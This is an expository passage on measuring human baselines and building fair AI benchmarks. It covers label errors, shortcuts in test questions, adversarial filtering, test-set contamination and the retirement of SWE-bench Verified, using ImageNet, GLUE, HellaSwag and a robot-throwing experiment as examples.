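GLUE is a set of nine English tests, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured how well people do on it, using online workers paid an average of $17 an hour. The workers read brief instructions, practised on 20 examples per task, and qualified if they got at least 65 percent of these right. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test examples per task. The majority answers scored 87.1 overall, against 83.9 for the best system of the day.

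The human score on the grammar task depended on who was tested. The workers scored 66.4 on a scale that runs to 100, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. The best system scored 65.4, so it was one point or about six points short of human level, depending on which group is used for comparison.

Practice mattered even more in judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The workers got 80.4 percent right and BERT got 89.3 percent, but BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. When Nangia and Bowman cut the training set to 1,000 pairs, BERT's accuracy fell to 77.8 percent. They had also struggled to write instructions that matched the official labels. BERT could learn the labellers' habits from the training data, while the workers had only 20 examples.

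SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, filtered workers more strictly. When its creators collected human scores themselves, they admitted only workers who did at least as well as the median worker during training, then took a majority vote of five (*SuperGLUE* (2019)). This baseline should be well above what a typical worker would score alone.

Even so, the best systems soon beat the human baseline on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reported that on almost every task, the systems had answered the full test set while people had answered only a sample, in one case about 3 percent of it. Most of the human scores came from majority votes, but one was an average of individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and the $3.60 task was one of those where people trailed. Low pay probably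 held some human scores down, while the filtering and voting pushed others up. The paper concluded that the results could not establish whether machines or people were better at these tasks.

Human accuracy on a test can depend as much on the conditions as on who takes it. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 960 questions about pictures from ten existing benchmarks. They varied how long people saw the picture and whether they read the question beforehand. They also reduced every question to two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent.

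| Time with the picture | Question first shown | Human accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7 |
| As long as they liked | After the picture | 75.8 |
| As long as they liked | Before the picture | 81.0 |

Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat the people who got only a glimpse and weren't told the question in advance. Only six beat the people who knew the question and could take their time. On one of the ten benchmarks, the gap between the hardest and easiest conditions was 24 points.

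Kang and colleagues recommend the easiest condition as the standard because it is closest to how researchers test models, but it doesn't measure the best people can do. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95 percent, but people in these experiments scored at most 60.6 percent. The most likely reason is that the pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide and nobody could zoom in, so the details were too small to make out. The published score also comes from more questions and a different answer format, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

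Readers usually have no way to check for such differences. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Another 28 percent gave a human score but not the number of people behind it. Only one report mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found similar problems across AI evaluation: samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models tested on different questions, and scores with no margin of error.

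Reporting checklists are one remedy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why. Declerck and colleagues would also have developers report participants' pay and training, and publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the baseline as an average, a vote or a best score.

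Newer tests use tasks that take experts hours, and the testers also have to decide how much help to allow. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, hired people with a PhD or equivalent experience, gave them up to five hours per task, paid $200 for each one they finished, and checked screenshots to make sure they did not use AI. *TasteVal* paid its experts to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours before they began, and banned AI help with designing experiments and interpreting the results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which the task is to build AI agents for businesses, let its human participants use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger of the two people on each task usually beat an agent running on the same model. This comparison measures what a person adds to the model, but not how the model compares with a person working alone.

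### The ceiling set by disagreement

A test-taker who answers every question correctly will still score below 100 percent if some of the official answers are wrong. For example, if a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 40 of the official answers are wrong, that test-taker will be marked wrong on those 40 and score 96 percent.

Other people lose almost as much. If *a* is the share of questions someone really gets right and *e* the share of wrong labels, the expected score is

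$$\text{score} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 4 percent of a test's labels are wrong, a person who is right 97 percent of the time scores 0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.04, or 93.2 percent. The second term counts the mistakes that earn a point because the question was wrongly labelled.

Suppose a machine is right on only 95 percent of the correctly labelled questions, but has learned the labellers' habits from its training data and reproduces 30 of the 40 wrong answers. It scores 912 + 30 points, or 94.2 percent. The machine beats the person by a percentage point, although it gave the true answer to only 922 questions and the person to about 970. A score of 98 percent on this test would be a warning sign, because the system would have to give the wrong answer to at least 20 of the 40 mislabelled questions.

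Declerck and colleagues found wrong labels in SuperGLUE. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. Another question, about what affects the motion of an object, has "mass of the object" as a right answer and "the object's mass" as a wrong one. Audits of other well-known test sets have also found wrong labels.

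Some test questions have no single right answer. Suppose 70 percent of people call a remark supportive and 30 percent do not. Two people picked at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. A machine that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time. If the testers use one person's answers as the key, the machine beats the average person by 12 points without understanding anything better. SQuAD1.1, a reading test, scored people similarly, by comparing one worker's answer with the others'. Declerck and colleagues think this probably understated how well people can do.

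People can often disagree with a benchmark's official answers. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7 percent of the time. On recognising supportive language, they agreed only 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than flipping a coin. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics, so agreement should be much higher for labelling photographs or filling in missing words. For subjective questions, they suggest scoring a machine by how closely its answers match the whole spread of human answers.

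Another option is to keep only the questions on which people agree. When Nangia and Bowman did this for GLUE, the human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5. This selection raises the test's ceiling but also favours people. Part of the human gain comes from the selection itself, since five people are less likely to be wrong when they all agree than when they split three to two.

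### Testing two well-known gaps

A score on a sample of questions would come out slightly different on another sample. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent questions, and for an average over *m* people whose scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{p} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

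The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. By convention, researchers treat a gap as more than noise if it is at least about twice its standard error.

ImageNet's human error rate of 5.1 percent comes from one person who labelled 1,500 images. Its standard error is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or 0.57 percentage points. The 2015 program's error rate of 4.94 percent comes from 100,000 images, so its standard error is only 0.07 percentage points.

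In the throwing experiment, the 15 volunteers averaged 80.1 percent with a spread of 10.8. If that spread is the standard deviation, the standard error of the average is 10.8 / √15, or 2.8 points. The robot landed 82.3 percent of its throws. Zeng and colleagues tested it for 1,000 attempts, and it picked something up on 73.2 percent of them, so it made about 732 throws. The standard error of its success rate is therefore 1.4 points.

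| | ImageNet error (%) | Throwing accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.1 | 80.1 |
| Machine | 4.94 | 82.3 |
| Gap | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.57 | 3.1 |
| Gap divided by its standard error | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both gaps are well below twice their standard errors. If person and program were equally good at ImageNet, a gap of at least 0.16 points in either direction would occur about 78 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for throwing is about 48 percent. People and machines may still have differed. The throwing data, for example, are compatible with a robot eight points better than the average person or one four points worse.

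Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. The annotator would have had to label about 76,000 images to bring the human standard error on ImageNet down to 0.08 points, half the gap. At a minute each, that would have taken more than 1,200 hours.

The 1,500 images were enough to show that the person outperformed GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, which had an error of 6.8 percent on the same images. Only the images that one labelled correctly and the other got wrong help show which was better. There were 118 of these, and the organisers' counts imply that the person was right on about 72 and GoogLeNet on about 46. If the two were equally good, the split would be about even, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √118, or 10.9. The actual difference of 26 is 2.4 times that. The claim that a program outperformed the person in 2015 is based on a gap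 too small to interpret.

These calculations account only for random variation in which images were sampled. They don't account for which person was tested, which mattered far more on ImageNet, where the less practised annotator's error rate was more than twice the other's. A reliable estimate for people in general can't be calculated from one person's score.

The throwing experiment is better in this respect, because its standard error reflects differences between the 15 volunteers. With 80 throws each, luck alone would give equally skilled people scores with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The actual standard deviation was 10.8 points, so the volunteers also differed in skill, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If skill follows a bell curve, roughly four people in ten can throw more accurately than the robot, so the claim that it throws at human level needs that qualification.

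### Performance and competence

A low score can mean that the test-taker lacks an ability, or that something about the test kept the ability from showing. Psychologists call the underlying ability competence and the observed behaviour performance. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines should treat this distinction as carefully as those who study infants and animals do.

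Babies seem to know that things fall. When a puppet show makes an object float in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. They may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well. Removing a physical obstacle from a test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language instead. He learned words and short phrases but never the grammar.

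Firestone draws three guidelines from experiments on machine vision. The first is to give machines human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the network, the changes needed to fool it became visible, and people who briefly saw the altered pictures also tended to see a dog.

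Another approach is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they can't answer "none of these". When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

The last guideline is to adapt the task to each test-taker. People's ability to recognize a small patch of a photograph drops sharply when the patch shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually when researchers tested them on patches chosen for people, but it also dropped sharply on patches chosen for networks.

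Some differences between humans and machines remain even when the comparison is made fair. Nine networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone found no unfair condition that could explain this failure, and concluded that the difference was probably a deep one. The finding applies to the networks of that period, which worked quite differently from today's vision-language models.

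Human scores can also understate ability. About 18 of the ImageNet annotator's roughly 76 errors came from overlooking a category on the list, usually one that was obvious once someone pointed it out. Without those errors, the annotator's error rate would have been about 3.9 percent, lower than the 2015 program's 4.94 percent. The throwing volunteers got tired, so their scores understate their ability too.

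People might use hidden competence to excuse any failure. Firestone proposes testing the excuse by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the gap closes. A milestone should still record performance, because a household robot that knows how to load a dishwasher but never manages it is useless. But if a system fails, the testers should try the obvious changes of format before concluding that it lacks the ability.

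Success also needs careful interpretation, because a machine can match a person's score by quite different means. Ying and colleagues call a system human-level if it is as accurate as people, and human-like if its pattern of errors and uncertainty also matches theirs. A pocket calculator, for example, is far above human level at multiplication but not at all human-like. Milestones for general intelligence usually require only human-level accuracy.

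### Human level as a matter of time

Most of the baselines above depend on how much time people are given. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed including a time limit in the definition of AGI. Under his definition, a *t*-AGI does better than most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* for each one.

A 1-second AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as recognising an object in a picture or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For a 1-minute AGI, the tasks would include answering questions about a short passage, and for a 1-hour AGI, sitting an exam or diagnosing a patient. A 1-day AGI would have to write insightful essays and negotiate business deals. For a 1-month AGI, the tasks would include founding a start-up, and for a 1-year AGI, nearly everything people do. Ngo extends the idea to groups by defining a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as one that beats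 any *n* people working together for time *t*. He thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat eight billion people working for a year.

The scheme is appealing because it replaces a single threshold with a scale. Ngo expected longer tasks to be harder for machines, because staying coherent over a long project is difficult and training a system for such projects takes more time and computing power. Filling in a blank and naming an object are near the bottom of his scale, so even a perfect score on both would be evidence only about tasks of a few seconds or minutes. Throwing a ball is not on the scale, because the definition covers only cognitive tasks.

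The definition is hard to apply because someone has to list the cognitive tasks and decide how to count them, and a list with many programming tasks would favour today's models. The word "most" also allows large gaps. A system could qualify as a 1-hour AGI while failing at things a child can do in a second, such as counting the keys on a ring.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. The ImageNet annotator needed several minutes to identify some breeds of dog, which a dog show judge might name at a glance. What an expert can do in an hour also depends on years of training, and a search engine or an AI assistant would let them do more. The definition specifies neither, so testers would have to choose, and *ABC-Bench* and *AppSci-Bench* made opposite choices.

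The comparison also needs a limit on how much computing the machine can use. Otherwise, a system could beat an expert who has an hour by running a thousand copies for a week. Ngo doesn't set a limit, because he expects that a machine able to do a task at all will usually need very little of the world's computing power. He may be right, but a machine that needs a million dollars of computing to match an hour of a lawyer's work would have little practical effect.

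The human baseline becomes more expensive as *t* grows. To compare a machine with five experts on each of 50 month-long tasks, testers would have to pay for 250 months of work, or nearly 21 years.

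## Building a fair test set

Even a well-measured human baseline is of little use if the test questions are faulty. To build a test set, researchers choose what to sample, collect or write the examples, decide on the correct answers and release the set. Mistakes at any of these steps can raise or lower scores, and even a good test gets worse over time as its questions leak into training data.

### Choosing what to sample

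A test set is a sample from something larger, such as all the photographs people might want a machine to recognise. Recht and colleagues showed how much results depend on the choice of sample when they built ImageNetV2. They took new photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and had online workers check them under nearly the same instructions. The best program's first-guess accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent. With 10,000 new pictures, chance could explain only about one point of that drop.

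The researchers suspected that the new pictures were less clear. At least ten workers had seen each picture next to a category name and decided whether it belonged there, so the researchers could vary how much agreement a picture needed. They made three versions of the test from the same pool of pictures and removed wrong labels from each by hand.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who accepted a picture (%) | Average change in programs' accuracy (points) |
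|---|---|---|
| Same agreement as the original test | 73 | −11.8 |
| Agreement of at least 70 percent | 85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most accepted pictures per category | 93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule moved the average score by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the worst and best of nearly all the neural networks tested. A program that scores 83 percent on ImageNet may therefore do much worse on other photographs, even ones from the same website. A milestone such as "94 percent correct" also depends partly on how clear the test's builders wanted the pictures to be.

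But the experiment also supports the old test. Researchers had spent years adjusting programs to do well on the same pictures, and the newest programs might have owed their lead to that. If so, they should have lost the most on new pictures. In fact they lost slightly less than the older ones. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points and the best program by 10.7. A straight line fits the results well, with accuracy in percent:

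$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, and the ranking of the programs barely changed. The old test was therefore good for choosing between two programs but poor at predicting how often either would be right. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a kind of over-adjustment that lowers every program's score on the new test by about the same amount.

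*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to luck in the workers' votes. The paper compares the problem to matching a pile of two-headed coins with a pile of fair ones by flipping every coin ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand comes up heads every time, and only more flips can distinguish it from a two-headed coin. Similarly, an unclear picture can pass for a clear one if it happens to get ten generous workers. The new pool contained more unclear pictures than the original test, which its builders had already filtered, so more of them got through.

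When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers, the workers accepted the originals 85.2 percent of the time and the replacements 80.7 percent. Correcting for this difference accounted for all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

Shankar and colleagues tested five human labellers and found that the new pictures were harder mainly for machines. Anyone who replaces a test set therefore needs to test how well people do on the new one too.

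### Shortcuts in the questions

Image tests can use existing photographs, but people have to write most language questions, and writers have habits. In a test called SNLI, the test-taker reads two sentences and decides whether the second is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, given the first. Online workers created the test by reading photo captions and writing one sentence of each kind for each caption.

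Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program, which only counted words and word pairs, on the second sentences alone. Nobody should be able to tell whether a sentence is true without the caption, but the program got 67 percent right. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34 percent. On MultiNLI, a similar test with more varied texts, the program scored 52 to 54 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the most common answer.

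The program was using shortcuts, patterns that reveal the answer even to a program that lacks the ability being tested. To write a false sentence quickly, workers often added "nobody" or "no", or said someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They also mentioned cats, probably because so many captions were about dogs. For a true sentence, they tended to shorten the caption or replace "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they added a reason, which made it longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the sample answers included animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick.

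Systems that saw both sentences also seem to have relied on these patterns. One of the best systems scored 86.5 percent overall, but 93.4 percent on the questions the simple program had answered correctly and 72.7 percent on the rest. Some of this gap may exist because the first group of questions was also easier in other ways.

Deleting guessable questions may not help. If the builders remove every false sentence containing "no", the remaining sentences with that word will all be true or possible, so "no" becomes a clue that a sentence isn't false. Gururangan and colleagues suggest spreading such words evenly across the answers instead, much as the paired sentences of the Winograd test do.

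Testing a system on half of each question is an easy check, but a low score does not prove that the test is good. On *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a later test of the same kind, models that saw only the second sentence did poorly, but in two of its three rounds a model that saw both sentences did hardly any better.

Testers can check a throwing test in a similar way by covering the robot's cameras. If the robot still hits the boxes, they have not varied the positions enough. Aboaf's arm would still hit its target, because it never used a camera to find the target.

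### Adversarial filtering and HellaSwag

Test builders can also have software search for shortcuts while they are making the test. *SWAG* (2018) introduced this method, called adversarial filtering, and Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, improved it. A HellaSwag question gives the beginning of a video description or how-to article and four possible endings. One is the real ending, and the other three come from the following procedure:

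1. A language model writes many false endings for each passage.
2. The builders divide the passages at random into two parts. On one part, they train a classifier, a program that tries to tell real endings from false ones.
3. They run the classifier on the other part. Where it easily spots a false ending, they replace that ending with another from the supply.
4. They divide the passages again, train a new classifier and repeat the process until its accuracy stops falling.
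5. People read the results, and the builders replace any false endings that seem realistic.

The false endings that remain are hard for the classifier to spot but look wrong to people.

SWAG's builders filtered the false endings with simple classifiers that looked only at style, which reduced the classifiers' accuracy from 60 percent to nearly chance. People scored 88 percent, but BERT soon reached 86 percent. Zellers and colleagues then trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, and it still scored 74.8 percent. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4 percent, far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. The weak language model that wrote SWAG's false endings had left traces that the simple classifiers missed.

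For HellaSwag, the researchers used a better text generator, OpenAI's first GPT model, and made BERT the classifier. They also chose the length of the endings carefully. Two sentences gave GPT enough room to write nonsense that people would notice but BERT often missed, whereas BERT detected more of it when the endings had three. On the resulting 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6 percent, by majority vote of five, and BERT scored 47.3 percent even after training on tens of thousands of similar questions.

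As with LAMBADA, this gap partly reflects how the test was made, since its builders kept the endings that fooled BERT and removed the ones that fooled people.

Many of HellaSwag's false endings also look poor by current standards. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and people checked a sample of its judgments. In 69 percent of the questions, the false endings contained typos or bad grammar, compared with 24 percent for the right endings. In 85 percent, at least one false ending made no sense even on its own. In one such ending, the advice for improving the colour of a car seat is to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". About 8 percent of the questions had more than one right answer.

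Chizhov and colleagues then removed the passage and tested ten models on the endings alone. On average, 68 percent of their answers stayed the same. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, got 87 percent right with the passage and 65 percent without it. Contamination is unlikely to be the main reason, because the models also repeated many of their wrong answers. More likely, newer models can easily detect the clumsy text of a 2018 language model, even though BERT could not.

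The passage still helped, so HellaSwag measures something besides style, but a high score on it is weak evidence of common sense. Chizhov and colleagues recommend that every wrong answer make sense on its own and be wrong only because of the passage. Short blanks make this easier. On WinoGrande, where the answers are single words, a model fell to chance without the sentence, though the drop was small because it scored only 59 percent with the sentence.

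### Wrong labels

Every question also needs an official answer, or label, and many of these labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a way to find them without rechecking every example. A program trained on other examples predicts each example's label, and flags the example if it assigns a high probability to a different label from the official one. Five online workers then review each flagged example, and the official label counts as an error if fewer than three of them agree with it. About half of the flagged examples were errors.

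In ten well-known test sets, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average. The share ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles. For ImageNet, workers checked images that a program had flagged and confirmed 2,916 errors among the 50,000 validation images, or 5.8 percent. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the remaining images.

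Correcting the label errors did not change the ranking of programs on ImageNet. But larger networks had learned more of the labellers' mistakes than smaller ones, and did worse on the mislabelled images once the labels were corrected. On a test with more errors, a worse program could therefore score higher against the official labels.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, trace many of the errors to the original workers judging each category separately. A worker asked only about "quill" might accept a picture of a feather boa, and one asked only about "passenger car" might accept a school bus. Some categories are also practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Beyer and colleagues therefore had five people judge up to eight candidate labels side by side, and counted a program's answer as correct if it matched any of the labels kept.

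They also found that programs had learned the quirks of the old labels. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A program that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30 percent of the time. Two of the best programs matched it 71 percent of the time, so they must have learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. Each point gained on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the programs, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

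*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit so far. Seven trained annotators, helped by AI models, checked the whole validation set. They found that about 12 percent of the labels were wrong, 33.3 percent of the pictures showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Error rates differ between audits partly because the audits define errors differently. If a picture shows a desk and a monitor but is labeled only "desk", the label is wrong under some rules and only incomplete under others.

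With the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points for programs trained on ImageNet and by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose models. The general-purpose models had probably learned less about the quirks of the old labels, so the old test had understated how well they recognize images.

Volkov and colleagues doubt that anyone could label a set of this size correctly in one pass, because many problems appear only during the work. For example, their annotators had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. At first they labelled every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so they switched to labelling objects that stand out at first sight. When OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators about difficult pictures, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time.

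A throwing test mostly avoids this problem, since anyone can see whether the right object is in the right box.

### Contamination

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of the systems it is supposed to measure, which is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens. Text that developers collect from the web may include the test files. It may also include blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Practice questions for a later stage of training may closely resemble the test. Some developers also include test questions on purpose to get a better score.

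*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that new tests are hard to keep out of the next model's training data because people quickly copy them to other websites. Even a test with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when developers train a new model on an older model's answers.

The simplest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually cannot see the data. They can instead ask the model to complete a question from its first few words, or measure whether it assigns the exact wording an unusually high probability. Another method compares the probability of the questions in their published order with that of the same questions shuffled. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order.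 *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) reviews such methods and notes that later stages of training can hide the traces. The methods also do not show how much the contamination changed the score.

Singh measured this directly with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could not work out. Singh trained two copies of the same model, giving one the facts for half the tasks and the other the facts for the rest. Only one copy had seen the answer to each task, so differences in difficulty cancelled out.

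The copies that had not seen the answer were right about 25 percent of the time, as expected from guessing. Those that had seen it did 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points better, depending on the model and the kind of task. The gain was about the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed the names and structure of the data. Rewriting old questions therefore does not reliably remove the advantage of having seen the answers.

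These figures can't be used to correct scores on other tests. Each fact appeared 64 times in the training data, far more often than most test questions would, but the models remembered few of them. Unlike Singh's questions, real test questions are also often solvable by a model that hasn't seen the answer.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on dozens of models trained from scratch on data that contained up to 316 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply around 100, and larger models benefited more. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment that also found that larger models benefited more. Contamination can therefore exaggerate a larger model's advantage.

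*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear in training data than hard ones, which specialists often write under controlled conditions. Most of the useful information from an old test may therefore come from the few hard questions that are still unsolved.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both faulty answers and contamination. In each of its 500 tasks, a system receives a problem report from one of 12 open-source software projects and must fix the code. It passes if the fixed code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate task. AI companies routinely quoted their scores when they announced new models.

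*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause of the slow progress. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

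They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks. Some hidden tests were too narrow. In one task, the tests called a new function by a name that wasn't in the problem report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests were too broad. One report described a single bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

About 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. If nobody could solve them from the problem report alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, only three points above the record.

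A model that has memorized the original fix can do better, because it can reproduce the name the tests expect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a setting that the problem report did not mention but that a later version of the software had introduced. Contamination therefore helped most on the tasks with the worst descriptions.

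To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 rounds. All three reproduced details of some tasks that they could only have known from training. Gemini gave the fix for one task, with line numbers, when it had only the task's identification code. The questioning did not show how many points each model had gained from seeing tasks in training.

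OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

Automatic tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to review fixes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that had passed the tests.

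### Remedies and their costs

Developers cannot train on test questions they never see. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark, though it admits that these take a lot of work. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because testers have to send them to a company's computers to test a model that runs there. When the forecasting platform Metaculus asked for ideas about testing AGI, one commenter suggested that companies could promise not to record the questions.

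Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. Outsiders found the faults in ImageNet and HellaSwag because they could read the questions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published ranking come with the results of audits, checks for leaks, a list of any hidden requirements and a second score that leaves out questions with known faults. The organisers of a secret test could publish most of this without revealing the questions.

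In a throwing test, the test set consists of the room, the objects and the distances. Testers can lock the objects away to keep them out of data collected from the web. But robots have cameras, so the first robot to take the test records everything in it. The testers would have to test all the robots before any developer could use the recordings, or replace the objects after each robot.

Metaculus considered holding an annual event to test the most general AI systems on new tasks. The organisers would keep the tasks secret until then, because developers can tune a system to any test they know. They also wanted a numerical measure of generality, so that forecasters could predict each year's result and learn from their mistakes. *MMBench-Live* goes further by continually renewing a test of pictures and text.

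New questions make it hard to compare one year with the next. Even Recht and colleagues' careful copy of ImageNet turned out harder than the original, and a similar change in difficulty at an annual event could make real progress look like a decline. The organisers would need to test some older systems, and some people, on each new set of tasks. For throwing, this would mean keeping one robot unchanged and having it throw in every new room alongside human volunteers.

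In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed the "Turing-AGI Test". A machine or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access and ordinary office software. A judge, who can set any task, then designs a work assignment that lasts several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Ng argues that a fixed test covers only a small part of intelligence and that developers end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly.

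Having judges set work assignments is the best protection against shortcuts and contamination, but each trial takes days, and performance on one assignment is weak evidence of performance in the rest of working life. Judges would also differ in how hard they make the assignments, so a fair comparison would need many judges, and people would have to do the same assignments as the machines.

Ng's test takes place entirely on a computer, but the idea suits throwing well because a throw takes seconds instead of days. A judge could bring household objects and ask the robot to throw a wet sponge over a chair into a bucket. Several judges could each invent dozens of throws in an afternoon, and a person could attempt every throw too.

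Johnston's *The Toy Box Problem (and a Preliminary Solution)* describes an open scenario in which a robot receives a box of toys it has never seen. After playing with them, the robot has to predict how they and similar new toys will behave, and put everything back in the box without breaking anything. Testers can choose among four kinds of environment, from a flat virtual world to the real world, and four kinds of toy, from simple solid shapes to electronic devices.

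The scenario has no fixed scoring rule. Experts examine how the system works as well as what it achieves. Johnston admits that this is less objective than a competition, but it leaves developers little to tune for. The main drawback is that experts may disagree, and without a score nobody can say whether a robot has reached human level. In a throwing test, judges could use the same approach to explain the results, while the share of successful throws remained the official score. They might note whether a robot weighed an unfamiliar object in its hand before throwing it, or changed its grip after a miss.

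Testers who replace the objects each time can also keep them secret before the test and still let outsiders check the results. After the test, they can publish the objects, the distances and a film of every throw. Outsiders could then look for mistakes, and developers would gain little by practising with last year's sponge and bucket.

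## Published lists of milestones and what happened to them

In March 2016 Katja Grace of the forecasting group AI Impacts asked the public for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do but might manage before it surpassed people at everything. She planned to ask AI researchers when AI would be able to do each one. Enough time has passed to compare many of the researchers' answers with what happened.

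### How AI Impacts chose its tasks

Grace wanted tasks from many subfields of AI, some nearly within reach and some very hard. She preferred tasks close to existing, fairly narrow projects, because researchers would find those easier to think about. A five-kilometre race for two-legged robots qualified, but an interpretive dance-off did not because it would take a broader mixture of skills. She also looked for tasks that depended on a specific technical problem, such as learning from a single example, and for tasks tied to large changes in the world, such as replacing all drivers.

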